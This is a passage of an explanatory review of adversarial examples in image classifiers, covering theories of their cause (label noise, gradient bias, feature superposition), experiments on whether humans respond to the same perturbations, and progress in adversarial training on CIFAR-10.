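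The reply is fair, but a network that no longer used fragile patterns could still have bugs. It is less clear how much these bugs matter in practice, since Nakkiran needed ten extra networks and an extra term in the loss to isolate them. The difficulty of finding them doesn't affect robust accuracy, because a single successful perturbation is enough for an image to count as an error.

### Black and white squares

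Nakkiran then built a task in which, he argues, the data contain no fragile patterns. Every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either white, with every number near +1, or black, with every number near −1. The numbers vary by random noise of up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule that checks whether the average is above zero would withstand any change of up to 0.9 per number, because no number in a white image starts below 0.9.

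He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per number was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped after a single pass through the training images, the network was robust.

In Nakkiran's explanation, the network first learns the right boundary and then has to make exceptions for about a thousand mislabelled images. Only the random noise distinguishes a mislabelled white image from the others, so the network's output has to change steeply over short distances. The effect requires both wrong labels, which the network has to memorise, and noise in the images, which makes memorising them possible.

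The wrong labels alone don't force this outcome. Two white images in this task are typically about 4.5 apart in L2 distance, while a change of 0.01 to every number has a length of only 0.55. The network could therefore have output "black" in a small region around each mislabelled white image without changing its output elsewhere. Instead it became fragile almost everywhere, which must have something to do with how it fits exceptions.

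Other work supports the link between wrong labels and fragility. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that, given enough training images with random label errors, any classifier that fits all the labels must make errors close to a large share of inputs. Its experiments indicate that human labellers' mistakes do less harm than random ones. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that neural networks trained until they fit noisy labels were easier to attack, and that adversarially trained networks do not learn some of the wrong labels. But adversarial training also improved robust accuracy when no labels were wrong, so memorised mistakes can only be part of the cause.

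### What gradient training prefers

Networks can also be fragile without overfitting. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, training a two-layer network produces one that small perturbations can fool, although robust networks exist for the same data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data that fall into well-separated clusters. In that setting, the same tendency of training makes the network both fragile and accurate on new data.

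*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes one way this can happen. Suppose the training pictures form ten groups, five in each class, whose centres lie at a distance of 1 from the origin in directions at right angles to one another. One network adds up a picture's match with each of the five groups in the first class and subtracts its match with each of the other five. A picture at the centre of a group scores +1 or −1, so this network classifies all ten centres correctly. But a step of length 0.32 from a centre, spread over all ten directions, brings the score to zero. Another network finds the single best-matching group and assigns the picture to that group's class, and a step has to be 0.71 long to change its answer. With 100 groups, a step of 0.1 is enough to bring the first network's score to zero, while the second network's answer still changes only at 0.71.

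Training with only two labels tends to produce the first kind of network. In *Feature Averaging*, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two labels merged the features of different classes, while networks trained with all ten labels kept them more separate. *How benign is benign overfitting?* also found that more detailed labels raised robust accuracy. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on all ten labels and still have a robust accuracy of about zero, so more detailed labels do not solve the problem. The proofs also concern small networks and artificial data, so they show that training can produce this fault, but not how much of a ResNet-50's fragility comes from it.

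### Features that share space

Each layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers, and a network can store a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A list of *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. A network can fit in more features if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This is hard to avoid in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18 computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a list of 512 numbers.

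Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers, in directions 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network stores the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5, so the reading for feature 1 is

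a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

This works well when only one feature is present. If feature 1 has a strength of 0.6 and the others are absent, the readings are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, and the network can ignore the negative ones. But if someone raises features 2 and 3 by 0.15 each, the reading for feature 1 drops to 0.45, although feature 1 has not changed. A network that reports only features with readings above 0.5 would now miss feature 1.

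Most features are absent from most pictures, so the overlaps usually do little harm. But an attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary pictures don't contain. Each overlap in a large layer may be slight, but there are many of them. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, moving each by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the target's reading by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic for pixels.

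With three evenly spaced features, a network can still identify the strongest, because the overlaps lower all three readings without changing their order. With four features, this can fail. Suppose their directions are 90° apart, so feature 1 points the opposite way from feature 3, and feature 2 from feature 4. With strengths of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the readings for features 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.3. If feature 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the reading for feature 1 falls to 0.25, and the network picks feature 2. Feature 1 is still clearly the strongest, so this is a small adversarial example.

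### Varying the overlap in toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind. The network receives evidence for each of several classes, passes it all through a narrow layer, and has to name the class with the most evidence. The researchers could work out the right answer after any perturbation, and they controlled the overlap by changing the number of classes and the width of the layer. The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2.

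| Size of the narrow layer | 1 class per number | 2 classes per number | 3 classes per number | 4 classes per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 numbers | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When the layer had one number for every class, the network kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. In the crowded networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

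*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) used a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis varied how often each feature was present, because a network packs in more features when each one is rare. They measured how much a perturbation 10% as long as the average input worsened the reconstruction. The damage generally grew with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs.

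They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about twice as large without adversarial training. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their number of features would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

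### Superposition in image networks

The evidence from image networks is much weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18s adversarially trained at different strengths. They had no direct measure of superposition, so they used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Reconstruction worked better for the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

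Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would make the rebuilding easier, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. A network that has stopped using fragile patterns has fewer patterns to represent, so its features would overlap less. Its robustness could then come from the missing patterns rather than from the reduced overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues did change the overlap directly, though only at the end of the network. They inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and varied its width. The last column of the table below gives accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

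| Width of the layer | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap shaped the attacks. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between those classes predicted. Across all attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on uninvolved classes fell from 0.89 at a width of 2 to 0.16 at a width of 10.

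But the networks with little overlap were hardly any harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat last column as evidence that the fragility is not just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose and fell with clean accuracy. The same column is awkward for their own account, because reducing the overlap by four fifths let the network classify only about two more attacked pictures in a hundred correctly. Among the pictures that the network got right without an attack, the share it still got right under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not control, might explain why. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

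Critics have also objected that robust networks don't have the shape this theory implies. If a narrow layer holds as many features as a wide one, the features must overlap more, so deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained more than 1,200 networks and found the opposite. For a given amount of computation, robustness was higher in deeper, narrower networks, up to a depth-to-width ratio of about 7 to 3 on their scale, beyond which it fell quickly.

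This objection is weaker than it looks. A deeper network may spread its features over more layers, so its narrow layers need not be more crowded. Huang and colleagues did not measure superposition, and they used adversarial training throughout, which may have reduced the overlap. The effect of width is also unsettled. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) notes that earlier work got its best robust accuracy from wide networks, but finds that extra width can make a network's output less stable under perturbation.

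### Telling the explanations apart

Transfer is the easiest test to run, but it can't identify the cause of a fault on its own. Faults that depend on one network's random starting parameters should not transfer, and Nakkiran's perturbations don't. Attacks that do transfer need a cause that the networks share, and predictive patterns in the images are only one possible cause. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, 5% of attacks transferred when the features occurred independently. When the researchers made the features occur together in a fixed cyclic pattern, 98% transferred, because separately trained networks then arranged the features in nearly the same way. Networks could also share a fault because gradient training pushes them all towards the same fragile solution.

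Testing whether the patterns can be learned is more informative. Predictive patterns should pass the relabelling test, and memorised noise should fail it. High dimension alone doesn't predict either result, because it doesn't determine what the many small weights respond to. The test needs shifted labels rather than random ones because of the leak that Goh measured.

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can pass the test too, because perturbations "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This is only partly true in the four-feature example. The most efficient way to make the network pick feature 2 over feature 1 is to raise features 2 and 3 and lower features 1 and 4, all by the same amount. Raising feature 2 adds real evidence for the new answer, but raising feature 3 only exploits the overlap. A new network trained on such inputs would learn partly from the real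 evidence and partly from the overlap. Researchers could measure how much of this learning works on ordinary inputs by running the relabelling experiment on toy networks, where they know every feature.

The most direct test would be to remove the overlap between features throughout an image network, without using perturbed images, then attack the network. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for controlling superposition in real networks. Adversarial training can't replace this test because it also changes which patterns a network relies on and is associated with smaller perceptual manifolds, so all three explanations can account for the robustness it brings. If a network without overlap kept its clean accuracy and became much harder to fool, superposition would be the main cause. If it remained as fragile and a new network could still learn to recognise deer from its adversarial examples,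 the predictive patterns would be the better explanation.

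## Whether people ever respond to the same changes

All three explanations assume that people still judge the altered image correctly. For several years researchers mostly checked this by looking at the images themselves, and the altered panda still looked like a panda to them. Experiments since 2018 have found that people do respond to some of the same changes, but usually so weakly that the effect appears only in averages over many answers.

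### A glimpse of the picture

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reported the first thorough test on people, which limited viewing time to make the task hard. Thirty-eight people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a fifth of a second of visual noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbations changed the image by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. The researchers computed them to make ten networks choose the wrong one of the two labels. In front of each network, they added a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does.

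Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so for comparison the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that had not been used to make them. People made more errors with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. A later paper from much of the same team, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the aligned version.

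In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 levels and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target label more than half the time, and the same happened with spiders and snakes and with broccoli and cabbage. Poor image quality could not have caused this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

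A change of 32 levels is eight times the standard ImageNet budget, and people can see it. With unlimited time, they generally label the pictures correctly. However, when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the aligned perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. The researchers concede that the aligned perturbations may hide parts of the animal that people need to see. Because the gap of 4.6 points is about as large as the lower estimate for the brief displays, these hidden parts could account for a good part of the original effect, though not for the aeroplanes.

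### Two pictures and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much smaller changes, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. People saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. They ran three such experiments, with about 100 people for each class or pair of classes.

| Example of the question | The two versions | People | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
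|---|---|---|---|
| Which cat is more cat-like? | Perturbed towards "cat"; perturbed away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Which omelette is more cat-like? | Perturbed towards "cat"; same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Which omelette is more cat-like? | Perturbed towards "cat"; perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a weakness. In the first, the perturbation might make a cat more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. In the second, the aligned version looks more distorted than the mirrored one, although a control experiment suggested that people weren't choosing on that basis. In the third, people are asked a rather silly question, but this design is the most convincing because they chose differently from the same pair depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, a difference that neither sharpness nor distortion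 would produce.

The effect on people is tiny, though. With changes of 2 levels, people in the third experiment chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random 50-50 choices, it determined about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

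The task also removes the main obstacle to any effect on people, because both versions plainly show an omelette and neither choice contradicts what a person sees. When people had to label single pictures instead, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. A network that calls an omelette a cat has misidentified the picture, whereas these people still saw an omelette and slightly favored one version when that gave them no basis for choosing.

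Still, a bias in the predicted direction means that the perturbations contain something that both networks and people associate with cats. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account better than the idea that perturbations exploit bugs specific to one network. The perturbations came from several networks at once, which would favour patterns that networks share. A useful further test would be to show people Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool only one network. If those exploit only that network's bugs, they should not bias people.

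People may be responding partly to edges. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from a convolutional network with perturbations from a vision transformer, both aimed at the same class and limited to 16 levels. They chose the transformer's version 10 to 13 points more often than chance. Its perturbations had stronger edges, and the difference in edge strength weakly predicted which picture people chose (correlation 0.16).

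### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

Those edges may belong to faint, familiar shapes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* proposes that networks learn from such shapes. To make them visible, the researchers attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. Averaging the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph cancelled much of what differed between networks, and outlines such as a shark or a frog emerged.

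People looked at these averaged perturbations without the photographs and chose a class for each one from a list of 20. The researchers had rescaled the perturbations to make them easier to see. Twelve people judged each quarter of the set. The researchers left out the highest and lowest score in each group and reported an average of 80.7% correct, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

"Correct" here means the class of the original photograph, not the wrong label that the attack produced. The attacks did not aim for a particular wrong label, and the shape in the perturbation was a kind of negative that lowered the contrast of the shark's outline when added to the photograph. At about 5 brightness levels, the averaged perturbations cut the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network cut it only to 63.3%.

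So one effect of these attacks is to weaken features that people also use. But nobody in this experiment judged the altered photographs, and a person would still recognize a slightly fainter shark. The researchers also did not ask people to judge perturbations from a single network, which are the usual kind. They used the network VGG-16 instead of people, and it identified the right class for 5.5% of these perturbations, no better than guessing.

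The overlap may be smaller for more accurate networks. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks and compared where each perturbation fell with maps of the parts of the picture people find useful for recognition, such as an animal's face. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the worse the match tended to be (rank correlation −0.53). This evidence is indirect because they did not show people the attacked pictures.

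### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images in which people can see the pattern or the change, including the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. They told people that a machine had given these images surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. They recruited 200 people for each of seven experiments and 400 for the other. Each image stayed on the screen until the person answered.

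They mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was 98% in the first experiment and 88% when people had to choose among 48 labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure hides how rarely people and machine agreed. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, anyone who matched the machine twice counted as agreeing with it, and by this standard about 45% of blindfolded people would agree too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

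| Images | Possible answers | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 images to match to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
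| Altered digits | 9 other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface texture | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

One criticism is that people can guess what label a machine will give an image without seeing that object in the image themselves. An adult can likewise guess that a child will call a cloud a dog without mistaking the cloud for a dog.

 

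Zhou and Firestone tried to answer this objection with the experiment that simply asked "What is this?", and people's agreement with the classifier hardly changed. But participants still had to pick from a list, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants recognised most of the objects. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing, as a snakeskin shoe looks like a snake without appearing to be one. The output of a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot show this difference.

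The resemblance is also fairly shallow. Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the patterned images, with four labels to choose from for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when all four labels fitted the image's obvious features. Guessing would give 25%. The network had 1,000 labels available and labelled one image, which contains a glowing orange curve, "volcano" with over 99% confidence, but people also found "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" plausible. Agreement was at chance for new static images that the researchers computed from gradients.

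Dujmović and colleagues seem to be right about the size of the effect. Agreement of 10% among 48 labels is still about five times chance, so the images do contain clues that people can use. From those clues, the network assigns a single label with a certainty that people lack.

Neither paper tested the faint kind of perturbation in the panda picture. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon there, but suggest that this may be because of the limits of the eye and the screen rather than how people recognise objects. Those limits can't be the whole explanation, because many attacks use features that people see and ignore, as Dujmović and colleagues point out. The bias at 2 brightness levels also suggests that some of the faint signal gets past the eye.

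### Perturbations that do change people's answers

One experiment did produce wholesale changes in what people reported. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on ordinary ResNet-50s and on robust (adversarially trained) ones. They showed the perturbed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards, and offered nine answers, such as dog, bird and crab.

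With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations generated using a robust network led people to choose a label other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. The results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste did not cause these responses.

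These answers may not have been errors. An L2 budget of 30, spread evenly over a photograph, allows a change of about 20 brightness levels in each color value, and a perturbation can instead concentrate the change in the parts of the picture that matter most. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of only 19. Someone who calls the result a pineapple is describing it correctly. Similarly, if a perturbation adds enough of a bird to a picture of a dog, the answer "bird" isn't clearly wrong, and the picture is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense.

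Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same limit on the size of the change, left people's choices at the baseline level. The changes generated with a robust network were therefore an unusually efficient way to alter what people see, which is good evidence that robust networks share some sensitivities with people. However, people needed a perturbation about twice as large as another robust network did, and the experiment tested only changes already selected as effective using a network.

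### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for cases where robust classifiers and people disagree. They used controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently give different labels. In earlier work with such stimuli, based on digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, people tended to agree with robust models more than with ordinary ones. When both models were robust, the images were often unrecognisable, which made people's answers hard to interpret.

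To avoid this, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet instead of changing pixels freely. For each pair of four robust classifiers, they looked for images that one labelled, say, "lion" and the other "race car". They produced 1,008 images, many of them odd but all containing something like an object. Sixty people each judged 168 images, with no time limit, by choosing one of the two labels and stating how sure they were. Ten people saw each image.

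On images made so that two classifiers would label them differently, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because any answer a person gives matches exactly one of the two models being compared, so their scores on those images add up to 100%. Reznik and colleagues reply that no single model had to score 50%. If one model's boundaries had matched people's, it could have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower. It is therefore informative that none of the four came out clearly ahead, even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

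The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers had not used to make or select the images, so their scores did not have to average 50%. These classifiers matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The best classifier reached 73.2%. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not match participants more often, although a modest relationship would be easy to miss with only 17 models.

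Even this comparison somewhat favours the people. The researchers chose images that robust classifiers disagreed about, and the 17 are classifiers of the same general kind, trained on the same photographs. Nobody searched for images that people disagreed about. The 14-point gap shows that a model can share people's sensitivity to some changes and still have different boundaries between categories. Given this selection, the gap doesn't measure how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary pictures. It also provides little evidence about small perturbations, since the images did not have to be close to any photograph.

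### Changes that people notice and models ignore

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when it should change it. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits to cause this failure. For each digit, their program found the training digit of another class that overlapped with it most closely after small shifts and rotations, and used that digit to alter the original, within a limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

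| Largest change to any number (scale 0 to 1) | Success, made by program | Success, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One model tested on the images came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the program's images with changes of up to 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even when, as here, the correct label has changed.

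MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so after a change of 0.4 the dark areas are still below 0.5 and the bright ones still above it. A model that rounded every pixel value to 0 or 1 would give the same answer as before, but people see the new grey strokes and read a different digit.

Robust models matched people's new labels less often than an ordinary network did. Of the program's images at a budget of 0.4 that people had relabelled, the ordinary network gave the new label for 51%, and one model designed to resist perturbations gave it for 8%. These budgets are much larger than the usual ones for photographs. But the result undermines the assumption behind all such budgets, that a change within the limit does not alter the correct label. Whether that holds depends on the picture, because even a small change can cover up a small object.

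*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that moves a CIFAR-10 picture at least a set distance from the original while keeping the network's label the same. The network's accuracy stayed at 100%, as the attack was designed to ensure, while people's accuracy fell from 85% on the clean pictures to 8% at the largest distance. Adversarial training did not prevent this.

The human evidence is only a pilot with five people, who gave 12 judgements at the largest distance. They answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, so they mostly failed to recognise the object rather than seeing a different one. They did about as badly with random noise of the same size, at 5%. The pilot supports the modest point that a network can stay certain about a picture people can't read, much as with the static of Nguyen and colleagues. The digits are much better evidence of a real change of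 category.

### What remains of "never"

People sometimes respond to these changes in some way. In these experiments, though, no one who had time to look at a photograph changed by 8 levels or less reliably and confidently named a different object.

This support is weaker than it sounds because people and networks have not been tested equally. An attacker can compute a network's gradient and use it to search for weak points. Researchers have not been able to do this with people, so they have tested people with perturbations computed on networks, which is a weaker, black-box attack. According to Reznik and colleagues, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each person's visual system may have its own weak points that have stayed hidden for this reason.

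An attack tailored to one person would settle the matter. Researchers would collect many of that person's judgements, train a substitute network to predict them, and attack the substitute. They would then show the person the resulting images and use the answers to improve the substitute. They would keep every change within 8 levels, allow unlimited viewing, and ask the person to name the object freely and say how sure they are. As controls, they would test the person with flipped perturbations and show the attack images to other people. If the others still saw a dog while the targeted person confidently saw a cat, the picture itself would not have changed category.

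This would be slow because telling a 52% preference from a coin toss takes about 5,000 answers by the usual statistical standards, and a search would have to compare many possible changes. A failure to fool the person would also mean little by itself, so the researchers would need to attack a network in the same way, with the same number of answers and no access to its gradient. If the attack fooled the network but not the person, unequal access could not explain the difference.

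## Whether better training or larger models remove the problem

Training on perturbed images makes classifiers much harder to fool but does not remove the problem. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, ordinary networks classify about 0% of attacked images correctly, and the best model on RobustBench classifies only about 75% correctly. Size alone has not solved the problem either, since the large commercial models that describe photographs also fail on altered ones.

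### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry and colleagues proposed to lower the average of the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)],

where E is the average over all labelled images. The inner problem is the attacker's and the outer one is the trainer's. If a network brought this quantity close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation would fool it, whatever method an attacker used to search. Earlier defences had mostly aimed at particular attacks.

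A single training step on CIFAR-10 starts with a small batch of labelled images. The program moves each image to a random point within the budget of 8 brightness levels, then runs seven steps of PGD, of 2 levels each, against the current network. It computes the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels and adjusts the parameters to lower this loss. Each adjustment changes the network slightly, so the program has to compute new perturbations for each batch.

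It isn't obvious that training on the worst perturbations should work, because changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss has kinks and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. But in the experiments, the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

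The repeated attacks require a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues tried a version that needs less, using a single step of the fast gradient sign method, but it failed when they allowed large perturbations. The networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that this method produces but had no resistance to PGD.

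Adversarial training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify ordinary images. A fairly simple boundary can separate the images, but keeping it outside the perturbation budget around every image requires a more complicated shape, which a small network may be unable to produce.

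Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The same wide ResNet reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so robust training lowered its accuracy by about eight percentage points, which is typical. Bunzel compared nearly all the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The average loss was 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points for ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. At the tighter L2 budget of 0.5, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points. These averages are approximate because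 about half of the comparisons used a related design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, even with unlimited training data. The paper's example is a task with two classes, +1 and −1. The first number in each input equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other numbers is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero in one class and slightly below zero in the other.

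Suppose there are 10,000 of these noisy numbers, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the mean therefore beats one that uses the first number. An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can shift the mean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the better classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same change can't flip the sign of the first number, which is always +1 or −1.

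No classification rule can avoid the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Consider inputs whose first number indicates +1 while the rest indicate −1. In ordinary data, almost all such inputs belong to class −1, where they make up 5% of the inputs. Under attack, 95% of class +1 inputs look exactly like this. A classifier that labels a fifth of such inputs +1 gets 1% of ordinary class −1 inputs wrong and 19% of attacked class +1 inputs right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can achieve a better ratio. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Relying on the first number alone gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

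The noisy numbers are non-robust features, a term Ilyas and colleagues later defined precisely, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the network from using them. The theorem depends on the first number, which is the robust feature, being wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, so the proof doesn't establish whether the same trade-off applies to photographs.

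Human vision seems to show that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models use fragile clues that people ignore. They also found an exception to the trade-off when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST. In those cases, adversarial training raised accuracy on unperturbed images, apparently because the perturbed images served as extra training examples. The advantage shrank as they added real images, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy.

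### Robust accuracy since 2017

CIFAR-10 has the longest record of progress. The first row of the table is an ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested. The last row is a model from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It was still the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench when Bunzel surveyed the list in July 2026.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 8/255 |
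|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The 2017 figure was measured against PGD and the others against AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the real improvement is probably a little larger than it looks. The record reached 71.07% in 2023, between the second and third rows. RobustBench lists no model from after 2024, and better ones may exist outside it.

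Much of the gain came from more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, but researchers can now produce millions more with image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different synthetic images.

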